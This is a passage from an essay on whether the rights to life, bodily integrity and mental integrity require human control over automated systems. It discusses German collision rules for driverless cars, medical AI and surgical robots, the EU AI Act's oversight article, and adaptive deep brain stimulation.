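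Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, describes the objection that a state that lets algorithms decide about life and death could seem to approve of valuing some lives more than others.

The Ethics Commission also raised a worry that is closer to the human-decision argument. It imagined a driver on a hillside road who must either risk killing children playing ahead or go over the cliff and die. If software makes this choice, the driver may die because of an "external decision" by a programmer who knew nothing about the situation, even if the programmer chose correctly. This is a good reason not to let a carmaker sacrifice the person inside without asking her. But it doesn't support human control for the children's sake, because the driver's decision is as external to them as the programmer's.

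It is also unclear what the children would lose if a programmer decided. A driver on that road has perhaps a second and will probably act by reflex, while programmers can think about the value of a life for months and publish their conclusions. Programmers cannot see the people involved, which was Heyns's objection to deciding in the abstract to kill. But in a second a driver could learn little about strangers beyond their age, sex and build, which the commission wants software to ignore. So if the right to life includes a claim that a person decide, the programmers' rule seems to satisfy it at least as well as a driver's reflex does. Not every rule is acceptable, though, as the airliner case shows.

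The German road traffic statute of 2021 adopted only some of the commission's rules. It requires a driverless car to have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, the system must give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

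*The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge 2022) points out that the statute does not define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may hit a jaywalker rather than someone obeying the law. The statute also has no clear rule on whether a car may consider the number of people at risk. Kriebitz and colleagues, including Lütge, a former member of the commission, find it plausible that the statute follows the commission in refusing to offset lives, but they want public authorities, not companies, to settle this. A German ordinance of 2022 adds that a car may not prioritise protecting its occupants over protecting people outside it. European Union rules from the same year are similar, and neither set of rules covers the number of people at risk.

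### Two pedestrians or one

Suppose a driverless car's brakes fail. It can stay in its lane and hit two pedestrians, or swerve and hit one man standing in the next lane. Assume for now that anyone it hits will die.

A rule against trading lives seems to require the car to hold its lane, because the man is in no danger unless the car turns towards him. But in the airliner case, hijackers threatened the people on the ground and the state had to decide whether to intervene, whereas here the car itself is the threat and kills two people if it holds its lane. The philosopher Philippa Foot discussed a similar case in 1967, in which the driver of a runaway tram must hit either five people or one. She thought it permissible for him to steer towards the one, because he is choosing between two ways of killing, not between killing and failing to help.

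The Ethics Commission could not agree about such cases. It refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several others, but it thought that saving as many as possible might be reasonable if several people were already in immediate danger. It recommended further study. This exception covers the example only if the man in the next lane counts as already in immediate danger because the car could reach him.

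A rule that minimises expected injury requires the car to swerve, since one death is better than two. But suppose the two pedestrians can see the car coming and each has a 30 per cent chance of dying if it holds its lane, while the man has his back turned and would have a 70 per cent chance of dying if it swerves. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 if the car holds its lane and 0.7 if it swerves, so the rule now requires it to hold its lane, even though this endangers more people.

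This rule can also conflict with the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. An old man is more likely than a young man to die from the same impact. If the car had to hit one of them, software that predicted deaths as accurately as possible would steer it towards the young man because of his age. To obey the statute, the software would probably have to estimate harm from factors such as speed and angle, and treat every body as equally fragile.

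The last rule is one that people would choose before they knew where they would be standing. If each of the three pedestrians is equally likely to be in any of the three places, and every impact is fatal, each has a two in three chance of dying when the car holds its lane and a one in three chance when it swerves. All three would therefore choose swerving. With the other odds, each would have a 20 per cent chance of dying if the car held its lane and about 23 per cent if it swerved, so all three would choose holding the lane. As long as everyone is equally likely to be in each place, this rule always agrees with minimising expected deaths, but it is justified because it is better for each person, not just because it reduces the total.

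### Agreeing to a rule beforehand

The Ethics Commission used this justification. It thought programming a car to reduce the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if this lowered the risk to every road user equally. The rule would then have been in the interest even of people who later died because of it, since nobody could have known who they would be when the engineers wrote it. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects people in general but harms a few whom nobody can identify beforehand.

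The claim is only that pedestrians would have had good reason to agree to a collision rule if someone had asked them. Nobody has to claim that they agree to it by leaving the house, which would be the kind of consent that the Constitutional Court called a fiction.

However, much the same could be said for the aviation law. When parliament passed it, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane. Suppose a plane with 100 people on board is about to hit a building with 1,000 people inside. If the state does not fire, all 1,100 people die, and if it fires, only the 100 on the plane die. So if ministers never made mistakes, a policy of firing would lower the risk to people in tall buildings without raising the risk to people on planes. Yet the Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down.

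A defender of the collision rule could reply that a minister would have had to decide on the day to kill those particular passengers, whereas nobody decides to kill the particular pedestrian the car hits. On this reply, a last-minute human decision makes the killing worse, which is the opposite of what the human-decision argument implies. The reply also doesn't explain why the Court objected to parliament's authorisation, which was as general as any computer program.

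The person the car hits can also say that he has been used for the benefit of others, whatever his chances were beforehand. Strictly speaking, he does not seem to have been used, because the swerve would save the other two just as well if he were not there. Someone who pushed him in front of the car to stop it would be using him. But the passengers' deaths would not have helped to stop the hijackers either, and the Court still said that the state would be killing them as a means. It seems to have been enough for the Court that the state would decide that these people must die so that others could live.

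On that broader view, the man in the next lane has a serious complaint. But the other two have a similar complaint about a rule that keeps the car in its lane, since somebody chose that rule too. Software that tossed a coin would give each of the three an even chance of survival, but it would raise the expected number of deaths from one to 1.5.

Courts outside Germany may be less strict, particularly about risks that fall short of near-certain death. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered a siege in a Moscow theatre that Russian forces ended with a gas that killed more than 100 hostages. The court held that using the gas had not violated the hostages' right to life, partly because they had a real chance of surviving, but that the authorities had violated it by organising the rescue so badly. In this respect, a swerve that might not kill anyone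 is more like the gas than like a missile. But the forces were also trying to save the hostages, whereas the swerve does not help the man it endangers.

Even if the commission's argument is sound, its condition that everyone's risk is reduced equally is hard to meet. Suppose a car will kill two pedestrians walking together if it holds its lane, or one walking alone if it swerves. If a person in such an accident has a chance *s* of being the lone pedestrian, she dies with probability 1 − *s* if the car holds its lane and *s* if it swerves. Swerving is therefore better for her only if *s* is less than a half. The average value of *s* is one third, because one of the three pedestrians in each accident is alone. But for a postman who nearly always walks alone, *s* might be 0.9. A rule of swerving would then raise his chance of dying in such an accident from 10 to 90 per cent.

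The postman would not choose this rule on its own, but he might accept software that contained it if that software made him much safer in other traffic situations, as driverless cars probably could. So it may be better to ask whether people have reason to accept the whole program than to examine each rule separately.

### How ordinary driving distributes risk

Dilemmas like the one in the example are very rare. Nobody seems to have counted them, but crash records give a rough upper limit. Waymo's driverless cars had a crash that killed or seriously injured someone about once every 90 million miles, a distance that would take someone driving 10,000 miles a year 9,000 years to cover. Dilemmas that ended as badly as the one in the example cannot have been more common than those crashes.

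Software distributes risk whenever it plans an ordinary journey. Kriebitz and colleagues mention the distance a car keeps from cyclists and trucks. If a car passes between a cyclist and a truck, moving away from the truck makes its passengers safer and the cyclist less safe. Speed also affects risk, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that slows from 50 to 40 kilometres an hour beside a row of parked vans needs 36 per cent less distance to brake. This makes a child who runs out from behind a van safer, but adds 18 seconds per kilometre to the passengers' journey.

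These small choices can matter more than the dilemmas because cars make them so often. As an invented example, suppose a country's driverless cars pass cyclists a billion times a year, and leaving less room adds a one in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist each time. That would add ten expected deaths a year. If the same cars faced the dilemma with the three pedestrians twice a year, swerving instead of holding the lane would save two lives.

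Engineers also set these distances and speeds in advance, so anyone who objects to rules written years earlier should object to these settings too. The argument from equal risk fits the settings somewhat better than it fits the brake failure, because they only change the odds slightly and do not direct the car at anybody. But cyclists could still complain if engineers made passengers safer by putting cyclists at greater risk. The Ethics Commission wanted cars to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which supports the cyclists' complaint. The statute's ban on weighing personal characteristics applies only when danger to life is unavoidable, so a car may presumably still slow down more for a child at the kerb than for an adult.

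## Bodily integrity: control by the patient and control by the doctor

Unlike a pedestrian, who has no say in the software of the cars that drive past her, a patient usually has a say in what happens to her body. If a surgeon operates on a competent adult against her will, he violates her right to bodily integrity even if the operation succeeds, and the EU Charter requires free and informed consent in medicine. Patients therefore had a strong form of human control over medicine long before AI.

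People who call for human control of medical AI usually mean control by clinicians rather than patients. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) reviewed 42 publications from 2016 to 2021 that use the phrase "meaningful human control" in connection with health. Where a passage made clear who should control the system, they counted clinicians 25 times, patients five times and designers four times.

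Control by the patient and control by the doctor can exist separately. A surgeon who operates by hand on a patient who has refused has full control of the scalpel, while the patient has no control. A patient who knowingly chooses a robot that operates alone has exercised her control, though no doctor has any during the operation. The first case plainly violates bodily integrity, but showing that the second does too would require a further argument.

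### What a patient controls by consenting

Consent gives patients only limited control over AI. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement in the implementation*, which discusses the British health service, patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of a decision that AI has guided. But doctors decide which tests to run and how laboratories process samples. It is less clear that a patient could stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse slides of her tissue.

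This makes some sense if the right is about the body. A biopsy needle enters the patient's body, whereas the tissue on the slide has already left it. She could still agree to the biopsy only on the condition that a person reads the slide. The hospital could decline, and she would have to choose between a biopsy on its terms and no biopsy. But if the hospital accepted her condition and used AI instead, she could reasonably say that she had never agreed to that biopsy.

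Consent also has to be informed. Some doctors use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to summarise records or suggest diagnoses. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) argues that doctors should tell patients whether they use such a model, what it does, whether patient data leaves the hospital, how far a human reviews the output, and what remains uncertain. Even then, a patient may know that her doctor uses a model without understanding whether it tidied up his notes or largely determined her treatment.

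A patient may need to know about the surgeon's power to overrule a surgical robot in order to judge the risk, according to Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019), quoted by Hille and colleagues. This knowledge matters most when the robot is new and nobody has reliable statistics about it. If a hospital tells a patient that a surgeon will supervise the robot, but the surgeon is supervising three robots in three rooms, the patient faces a different risk from the one she accepted.

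### Whether the right also requires a doctor in control

A clinician can fill all three roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini give to the human who controls a weapon: catching the machine's errors, answering for the harm, and making sure that a moral agent makes the decision.

The safety argument is appealing in medicine because patients can seldom check a recommendation themselves. Temsah and colleagues note that a language model can sound authoritative while getting a drug or a diagnosis wrong, or leaving out a serious possibility. They conclude that these models should support doctors' decisions, not make final ones. As with weapons and cars, though, this conclusion depends on how good the models are and whether doctors catch their errors.

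Ficuciello and colleagues argue that accountability requires humans to oversee robots, because robots have no moral duties and nobody can blame or punish them. They divide the duties of oversight among doctors, hospitals, insurers, engineers and manufacturers according to their competence. A surgeon may be responsible for damage a robot causes if she neglected her duties, and may have a good defence if she carried them out carefully. This is a reason to define everyone's duties before the operation, but it doesn't show that the surgeon's duties must include standing beside the robot.

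The human-decision argument changes most when it is applied to medicine instead of war, because a patient can agree to be operated on by a machine, while the target of a weapon has agreed to nothing. If the right to bodily integrity includes a claim that a person make grave decisions about one's body, the patient seems best placed to decide whether a machine should operate on her.

A defender of clinical control can reply that the patient decides only to have the operation. If the surgeon finds an unexpected tumour, someone else must decide what to do, because the patient is unconscious. This is also true when a human operates. The patient delegates those decisions, and the question is whether she may delegate them to a machine. The defender might say that she may delegate them only to someone who understands what her life is worth. But if she had understood the choice and preferred the machine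 because fewer of its patients died, it would be strange to insist on this for her sake.

This reply has limits. A patient who agrees to an operation has not agreed to careless treatment, and a state must make rules that compel hospitals to protect patients. It may forbid autonomous surgery until there is good evidence that it is safe, just as it withholds unlicensed drugs from patients who want them. A choice can also be less free than it looks. If a patient chooses the robot because the wait for a surgeon is two years, she has consented, but her consent does little to justify the wait. Some patients cannot choose at all, because they are unconscious, very young or severely confused.

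Hille and colleagues also emphasise that individual preferences matter in medicine in a way they do not for weapons. Patients differ in how much control they want, and so do their relatives. One patient may want to understand every step, while another may want the best surgeon or the best machine without hearing the details. A rule that always puts the doctor in control would not suit either patient perfectly.

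Their review is little help in working out a better rule, because most of the literature it covers is vague. Of the 168 passages they analysed, 124 gave no purpose for human control. In most of the rest, the purpose was to keep AI in line with ethical or legal norms (23 passages) or to make somebody responsible (22). Only eight of the 42 publications mentioned the tracking and tracing conditions, and 28 had no more than a paragraph or two on meaningful human control.

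Hille and colleagues propose asking three questions about any system: who makes control possible, who exercises it, and who checks afterwards that it worked. They also worry that "meaningful human control" could become a label that justifies using a system without anyone asking whether it should be used. *Outgrowing the infancy?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023), a short summary of the review, calls this "MHC-washing", after greenwashing. For example, doctors might understand, supervise and be able to switch off a diagnostic program that nobody has tested on children. They would be in control of it, but using it on a child would still be irresponsible.

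### The right to refuse AI

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who work on the ethics of medicine and technology, argue that patients should have a right to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They give three kinds of reason. Physicians help patients form preferences and act on them, which AI might not do. AI systems can be biased and opaque. And a patient may have rational concerns about how AI will affect health care and society.

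The third reason is the most surprising, since it has nothing to do with the patient's own treatment. It also raises a problem for the approach. If the right depends on having rational concerns, someone at the hospital has to decide whose concerns are rational, and would presumably have to examine some patients' politics or religion. Patients can refuse surgery without passing such a test. A competent Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion even if her doctors think her reasons are mistaken and expect her to die. It seems better to base a right to refuse AI on the patient's autonomy, so that she does not need a good reason to refuse.

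That makes the right simpler but harder to provide, because it no longer excludes anybody. Suppose a radiologist needs ten minutes to read a scan alone and four minutes with AI, and a hospital scans 1,000 patients a week. If 20 of them refuse AI, the hospital needs two more hours of radiologists' time a week. If 500 refuse, it needs 50 more hours, and other patients will wait longer for their results, which affects their right to life and health too.

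Temsah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of claim a patient might make. She makes a negative claim when she wants the hospital not to do something, such as send her records to an outside company, and they give such claims considerable weight. She makes a positive claim when she wants the hospital to provide something that takes staff, time and money, such as a separate team that works without AI. They think hospitals should meet positive claims where it is safe and feasible, but do not owe every patient a parallel service.

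Refusing AI is unlike refusing a blood transfusion. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood asks her doctors to do less. A patient who refuses AI in diagnosis still wants a diagnosis, but asks her doctor to reach it in a way that he may consider worse. A doctor does not have to provide treatment that he thinks is needlessly harmful. If a surgeon relies on a robot to steady her hand in a delicate operation, the patient may refuse the robot but cannot make her operate without it.

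The expected harm also depends on who is refusing. Temsah and colleagues note that some groups of patients hardly appear in a model's training or test data. Someone from such a group may have good evidence that nobody knows how well the model works for people like her. If she refuses, she may be judging the risk better than a doctor who quotes the model's average accuracy.

*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to* finds that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. It is also unclear whether a patient's right to information requires doctors to disclose every use of AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts some decisions based solely on automated processing, but whether it applies to a medical decision depends partly on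 how much a human was involved. A doctor who approves whatever the program recommends may therefore weaken the patient's legal position without benefiting her health.

A right to refuse AI could also become meaningless. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* argues that the right matters only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. Some respondents to the survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* wondered whether there would still be one if AI became the standard way to read scans and people lost the skill of reading them unaided. A patient could then still refuse the scan or the treatment that followed, since that right protects her body, but if she refused only the AI, she would have no other way to get her scan read.

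Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, defend another right that may be easier to provide. They think patients should be able to get a second opinion on an AI diagnosis, though not necessarily from a physician. Perhaps another AI could give it.

The value of a second opinion from another AI system depends on how similar the two systems are. Suppose each misses five of every 100 cancers. If they make their mistakes independently, together they would miss only one cancer in 400. But if both learned from the same scans, they might miss the same five, and the second opinion would give the patient false confidence. A doctor who makes more mistakes than either system, but different ones, could be more useful than the second system. So safety can be a reason to want a human opinion even when the human is less accurate, provided there is a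 sensible way to decide between the two opinions when they differ.

Ploug has since helped propose a broader set of rights. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* lists rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data. The last right covers cases where nobody touches the patient, such as software diagnosing an illness from her online posts, so bodily integrity is a poor basis for it and privacy is a better one.

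### How much a surgical robot does by itself

Surgery is where machines most literally enter the body. Ficuciello and colleagues use a scale of six levels for the autonomy of surgical robots, which is roughly as follows:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements, scaling them down and removing tremor | Directs every movement |
| 1 | Guides or corrects the surgeon's movements | Operates, and can overrule the correction |
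| 2 | Carries out a task that the surgeon has chosen | Watches, and takes over if necessary |
| 3 | Works out strategies for carrying out a task | Chooses or approves a strategy, and watches |
| 4 | Performs a whole procedure | Supervises |
| 5 | Performs a whole procedure | Nothing |

The da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot, normally works at level 0, where the surgeon is clearly in control. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, most commercial systems are still at that level. In 2019, Ficuciello and colleagues called levels 4 and 5 speculative and concentrated on the lower levels.

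A level 1 robot can resist when the surgeon moves an instrument towards an area it should not enter, such as the wall of an artery. Ficuciello and colleagues require that the surgeon be able to overrule the robot, with enough time and information to judge whether she should. This is fairly easy if she marked the forbidden area herself. If the robot learned to find such areas from data, it may have put the boundary in the wrong place, so she has to check more often.

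The robot resists the surgeon in order to prevent slips. If she can overrule it with a slight push, it will not prevent many, but if overruling it takes several seconds, she may be unable to reach a bleeding vessel in time. So even at level 1, giving the surgeon more control can either increase or reduce the patient's protection.

At level 2, the right amount of supervision depends on the part of the body. The robot ROBODOC mills the thigh bone to fit an artificial hip, following a plan based on a scan. Bone is rigid, so the robot can measure it precisely and predict where it will be. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) has stitched the intestines of anaesthetised pigs. Both robots carry out a chosen task by themselves, but intestines move with breathing and blood flow, so a surgeon needs to watch STAR more closely.

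Both robots performed well. In a comparison of 78 hip replacements, all planned on the ROBODOC workstation, surgeons prepared the bone either by hand or with the robot. In the robot group, no thigh bone broke during the operation, and the implants fitted better on X-rays. STAR did better than expert surgeons on various measures of stitching quality. However, both robots are meant to work under supervision, and these studies compared them with surgeons working by other methods. The studies do not show how the robots would have performed unsupervised, so we cannot tell from them whether supervision is necessary.

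In most operations, a surgeon can take over if the robot fails. She may be unable to do so in microsurgery, because joining tiny vessels and nerves is at the limit of what human hands can do. If the robot stopped halfway through joining two vessels, the surgeon could have complete authority over it and still be unable to finish the job, so a stop button would protect the patient only if stopping was safe.

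Ficuciello and colleagues accept that surgeons might have to give up meaningful human control in some emergencies, for the patient's benefit. A later chapter, *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini 2024), again describes a possible conflict between control and benefit in microsurgery and emergency surgery. This is a significant concession, since Tamburrini is a leading defender of strict human control over weapons. It makes sense if control in surgery is required mainly to protect the patient. If control were owed to the patient whatever its effect on her, it would be hard to see why surgeons could give it up in an emergency.

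Supporters of level 5 imagine robots bringing good surgery to remote places that have no surgeons. Ficuciello and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon, because the robots might cost so much that only rich patients, astronauts or wounded soldiers would use them. But if a cheap one existed, a patient with a burst appendix and no surgeon within 500 kilometres would have to choose between an unsupervised robot and no operation. A rule that forbade the robot to operate, meant to protect her bodily integrity, would leave her body in a much worse state.

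### Eight gallbladders

In the most ambitious recent experiment, reported in *SRT-H* (Finn, 2025), a robot carried out part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. It succeeded on all eight without human intervention. One part of its software planned the next step and put it into words, including corrections when something had gone wrong, and another part turned these instructions into movements.

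The robot learned from videos of surgeons at Johns Hopkins University operating on dead pigs, with captions describing each task. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, it had to spend several minutes performing 17 tasks in a row, such as identifying ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting with scissors. The same team's earlier robot had done only single tasks lasting a few seconds each. Electronics360 reports that the robot was slower than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results.

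The 100 per cent success rate comes from only eight operations. A robot that failed in three out of ten operations would still have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs also lacked the bleeding and breathing movement that make soft tissue difficult to operate on. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can recover from some of its own mistakes in a long sequence of delicate movements, but it provides little evidence of how often a living patient would come to harm.

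Accounts of the experiment also differ slightly on how independent the robot was. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes a system that needs "only routine help from humans", while its subtitle, like Finn, reports no human intervention. Both could be true if people set up the instruments and the robot did the surgical work. The difference would matter in a hospital, because someone who is there only to change instruments may not be watching for errors, yet the hospital could still call her the human in the loop.

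### Machines that treat people without a doctor

Some much simpler machines already act on the body with no clinician in control. Automated external defibrillators, such as those in railway stations, analyse the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed. If they detect a rhythm that a shock might correct, some models prompt a bystander to press a button, and others deliver the shock themselves after a warning.

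When a bystander uses an automated external defibrillator, the patient is unconscious and has not consented, and the bystander may know nothing about medicine. The shock is still justified, because the patient would probably die without it and almost anyone in his position would want it. If bodily integrity required a clinician to control the machine, every such shock would violate it. The bystander who presses the button isn't really making a medical judgment, but he can check that nobody is touching the patient, so the button may be a sensible precaution for the people nearby.

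A closed-loop insulin pump is a harder case because it works all the time, not just in emergencies. It measures the wearer's glucose every few minutes and adjusts her insulin, even while she sleeps. Too much insulin can kill her. A doctor helps choose and set up the pump, but nobody approves each dose.

Here the patient has both kinds of control to some extent. She agreed to the pump, and she can also switch it off, change some settings and tell it about meals. She may understand it better than most doctors do, since she lives with it. If the law insisted that a clinician approve every dose, she could not use the pump at all, and would have to go back to managing her glucose herself, with nobody adjusting anything at three in the morning. (An implant that adjusts electrical stimulation of the brain works in a similar way, but raises further questions about the mind.)

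Her control still has a weakness. The pump responds to her glucose, but it can't account for the long run she plans for the afternoon unless she enters it. If a pump is easy to forget about, its wearer may also stop noticing when its sensor goes wrong. A good alarm would help her more than a doctor's theoretical authority over the pump.

### When supervision helps the patient

Whether a doctor's vetoes prevent more errors than they add depends partly on how accurate the AI is. Suppose it recommends the wrong drug for 50 of every 1,000 patients. A doctor who reviews every recommendation corrects 20 of these errors but wrongly overrules 10 of the 950 correct recommendations. Her review reduces the number of patients who get the wrong drug from 50 to 40.

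Now suppose that engineers improve the program until it is wrong for only ten patients in 1,000. If the doctor still catches two in five of its errors, she catches four and misses six. If she still wrongly overrules about one correct recommendation in 95, she adds about ten errors. About 16 patients then get the wrong drug with her supervision, compared with ten without it. Her supervision now does more harm than good, even though she is no worse at her job.

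In general, if the program is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the doctor catches a share *c* of its errors, and she wrongly overrules a share *v* of its correct recommendations, then supervision reduces errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*v*.

As *e* gets smaller, the doctor has to be much more selective about when to intervene. A hospital could help by having her review only the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

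This counts all errors equally, which is often unfair to the doctor. If the four errors she catches are fatal overdoses and the ten she adds are prescriptions for drugs that work slightly less well, the safety argument requires her to keep reviewing, even though her review increases the number of errors. What matters for bodily integrity and life is how much harm patients suffer in total and which patients suffer it.

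Hospitals can also raise *c*. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* lists what a supervisor needs: enough knowledge to judge the system, enough attention, the authority to decide, and interventions that work. Ficuciello and colleagues similarly say that control isn't meaningful if it is only a "perfunctory validation" of what the robot does. Even a senior doctor meets few of these conditions if she has 30 seconds per patient and no access to the program's reasons.

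Patients can catch errors too. A program may recommend a drug that once made a patient seriously ill because her record does not mention the reaction. She knows about it, but the doctor may not. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026) argues that unduly disregarding what patients and clinicians know weakens control over medical AI. If a doctor trusts the program over the patient's own account of her symptoms, the hospital loses one of its best checks on the program. So the patient's control and the doctor's control are different, but they can support each other.

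Doctors can also get worse at supervising. Temsah and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose skills as language models become a normal part of their work. A hospital that measured *c* when it introduced a program might find years later that its doctors caught far fewer errors, even though they had the same formal authority as before. Training them to work without the program from time to time would take resources, but it would preserve their ability to supervise it and to treat patients who refuse its use.

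### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible should be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Abbink and colleagues wrote that the draft's main goal was to keep humans in a "fail-safe" role, so the article fits the safety argument best.

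It requires oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, and does not require a doctor to approve everything the system does. An insulin pump could presumably comply if its wearer or a clinician could monitor it and stop it safely, without anyone approving individual doses. This seems right, because a person who had to approve each dose would mostly get in the way.

The article also does little for the patient's own control. It concerns the people who oversee a system, who in a hospital will usually be staff. It gives no veto to a patient who objects to a program. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* makes the related criticism that the Act mainly has providers and deployers assess whether a system is safe to operate, which is necessary for the patient's best interest but not enough.

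The requirement will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products. The delay does not affect the patient's right to refuse treatment, which never depended on the Act. But until then, a patient who accepts treatment will have to rely on other rules and on her hospital to ensure that whoever supervises the machine can stop it.

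## Mental integrity: brain stimulation and automated therapy

A patient who dislikes what a machine does to her body can usually tell her doctors to stop it. That safeguard is less reliable when the machine acts on her brain, because it may also change what she likes. Some brain implants now adjust their own electric current, and some chatbots offer therapy. Whether the right to mental integrity requires human control of them depends on what the right covers, which lawyers have not agreed on.

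### What counts as interference with a mind

Neither the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights nor the European Convention on Human Rights mentions mental integrity, but Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, finds that other rights protect it. Treatment that causes severe mental suffering can breach the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, and the Covenant's right to security of person covers injury to the mind. The European Court of Human Rights has also applied the right to private life to bullying at school, a well-founded fear of violence and damage to someone's reputation, so its case law doesn't require a mental illness. The effects must be "sufficiently adverse", but the Court has not explained how adverse that is. The threshold for interfering with bodily integrity is low. Taking a cheek swab without valid consent is enough,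 although it takes seconds and is usually painless.

Some scholars think the right to mental integrity gives people control over their own minds. If this means full control, nobody has it even when left alone, because people cannot drop a belief at will and do not choose most of their thoughts. Zohny and colleagues, whom Ligthart discusses, conclude that the right must concern interference by other people, but this leaves open which interference violates it.

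In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) proposed that an act threatens mental integrity only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, happens without informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. One of their examples is a criminal who hijacks a wheelchair that its user steers with brain signals.

Ligthart objects that this would shrink the right. Someone who terrifies a woman with threats over the phone would not infringe the right, because he reaches her mind through her ears, although European case law already covers some threats. The harm condition also seems both too broad and too narrow. A parent who sincerely tells his son that he is a disappointment may do him great harm, but nobody thinks the son has a legal right not to hear it. If someone secretly passed a weak current through a colleague's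 brain and made him kinder and happier, the colleague might be no worse off, yet this looks like a clear case of interfering with his mind.

Bublitz, Douglas and Forsberg count any significant interference with a person's mind without consent as an infringement of mental integrity. Bublitz includes improvements that the person did not ask for. Douglas and Forsberg exclude trivial influences, which they compare to waving a hand near someone's arm so that the hairs quiver, which is too slight to infringe his bodily integrity. "Significant" is vague, but Ligthart points out that courts already apply the term "private life", which is no clearer. A state can justify some interference, for example when a psychiatric patient urgently needs treatment that he refuses. Whether it can do so depends partly on how direct and harmful the interference is. The less chance a person has to think about an influence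 before it affects him, the stronger the state's reasons must be.

This third view seems the most plausible, and it covers both brain stimulation and conversation. It treats stimulation as more serious because a patient cannot evaluate an electric current the way she can evaluate an argument. But Levy and Ryberg doubt that people have as much control over what they see and hear as this view assumes, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

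The rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought also protect the mind. If a company copied the recordings from a patient's implant and sold them to her insurer, it would invade her mental privacy without changing her mind in any way. Freedom of thought protects what people think and believe, and the standard examples of violations are indoctrination and re-education camps. This right is absolute, whereas a state can justify some interference with mental integrity. An implant that treated a patient's tremor but left her irritable would normally raise a question only about her right to mental integrity.

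### An implant that sets its own current

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by passing an electric current through regions of the brain that affect movement. In the older, continuous form, a clinician sets the current and it stays there until someone changes it. The adaptive form works like this:

1. A surgeon implants electrodes that can both stimulate the brain and record from it.
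2. A clinician chooses a signal for the device to follow, usually the strength of "beta" waves, a rhythm in which bursts are common when the patient's medication is low.
3. The clinician sets one or two thresholds for the signal, and limits for the current.
4. With one threshold, the device raises the current when the signal is above it and lowers the current when the signal is below it. With two, it raises the current above the upper threshold, lowers it below the lower one, and otherwise leaves it alone.
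5. The device repeats this all day, and nobody approves the changes.

The algorithm is closer to a thermostat than to a chatbot, but it acts on the brain without a person approving each action, which is enough to raise the question of human control.

Medtronic (2025), which makes the device, announced on 24 February that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved it. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports the main trial, which enrolled 68 people with Parkinson's disease who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Forty of them tried the two-threshold mode and 35 tried the one-threshold mode. Patients kept diaries of the time when their symptoms were under control and they had no troublesome involuntary movements. A patient met the goal by losing less than two hours of this time a day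 compared with continuous stimulation. The target was for 50 per cent of patients to meet it, and 91 per cent did in the two-threshold mode and 79 per cent in the one-threshold mode. The one-threshold mode used 15 per cent less electrical energy than continuous stimulation. All but one of the side effects of stimulation went away while clinicians were still adjusting the settings, and no serious device problem occurred in the ten-month follow-up.

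These results show that the adaptive device was about as good as the older one for most of these patients, not that it was better. The researchers chose the two-hour limit after the fact, and patients knew when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation. According to HMP Global Learning Network, more than two-thirds preferred the adaptive form, but some may have liked it because it was new. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* cites an analysis of 19 studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, in which adaptive stimulation improved movement by about 34 per cent more than continuous stimulation did. Other studies found no difference between the two.

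The trial compared two kinds of stimulation that both run without a clinician adjusting the current between appointments. A clinician could not adjust it as often as the adaptive device does. If the device made one change a second, a clinician would have to approve 86,400 a day. The safety argument can therefore support requiring a clinician to choose the settings well and check them later, but not to approve each change. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients, clinicians had difficulty choosing the signal and the thresholds, and electrical artefacts made some devices adapt wrongly. Six of the eight still chose to keep the adaptive setting.

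### Whether consent covers a change of mood

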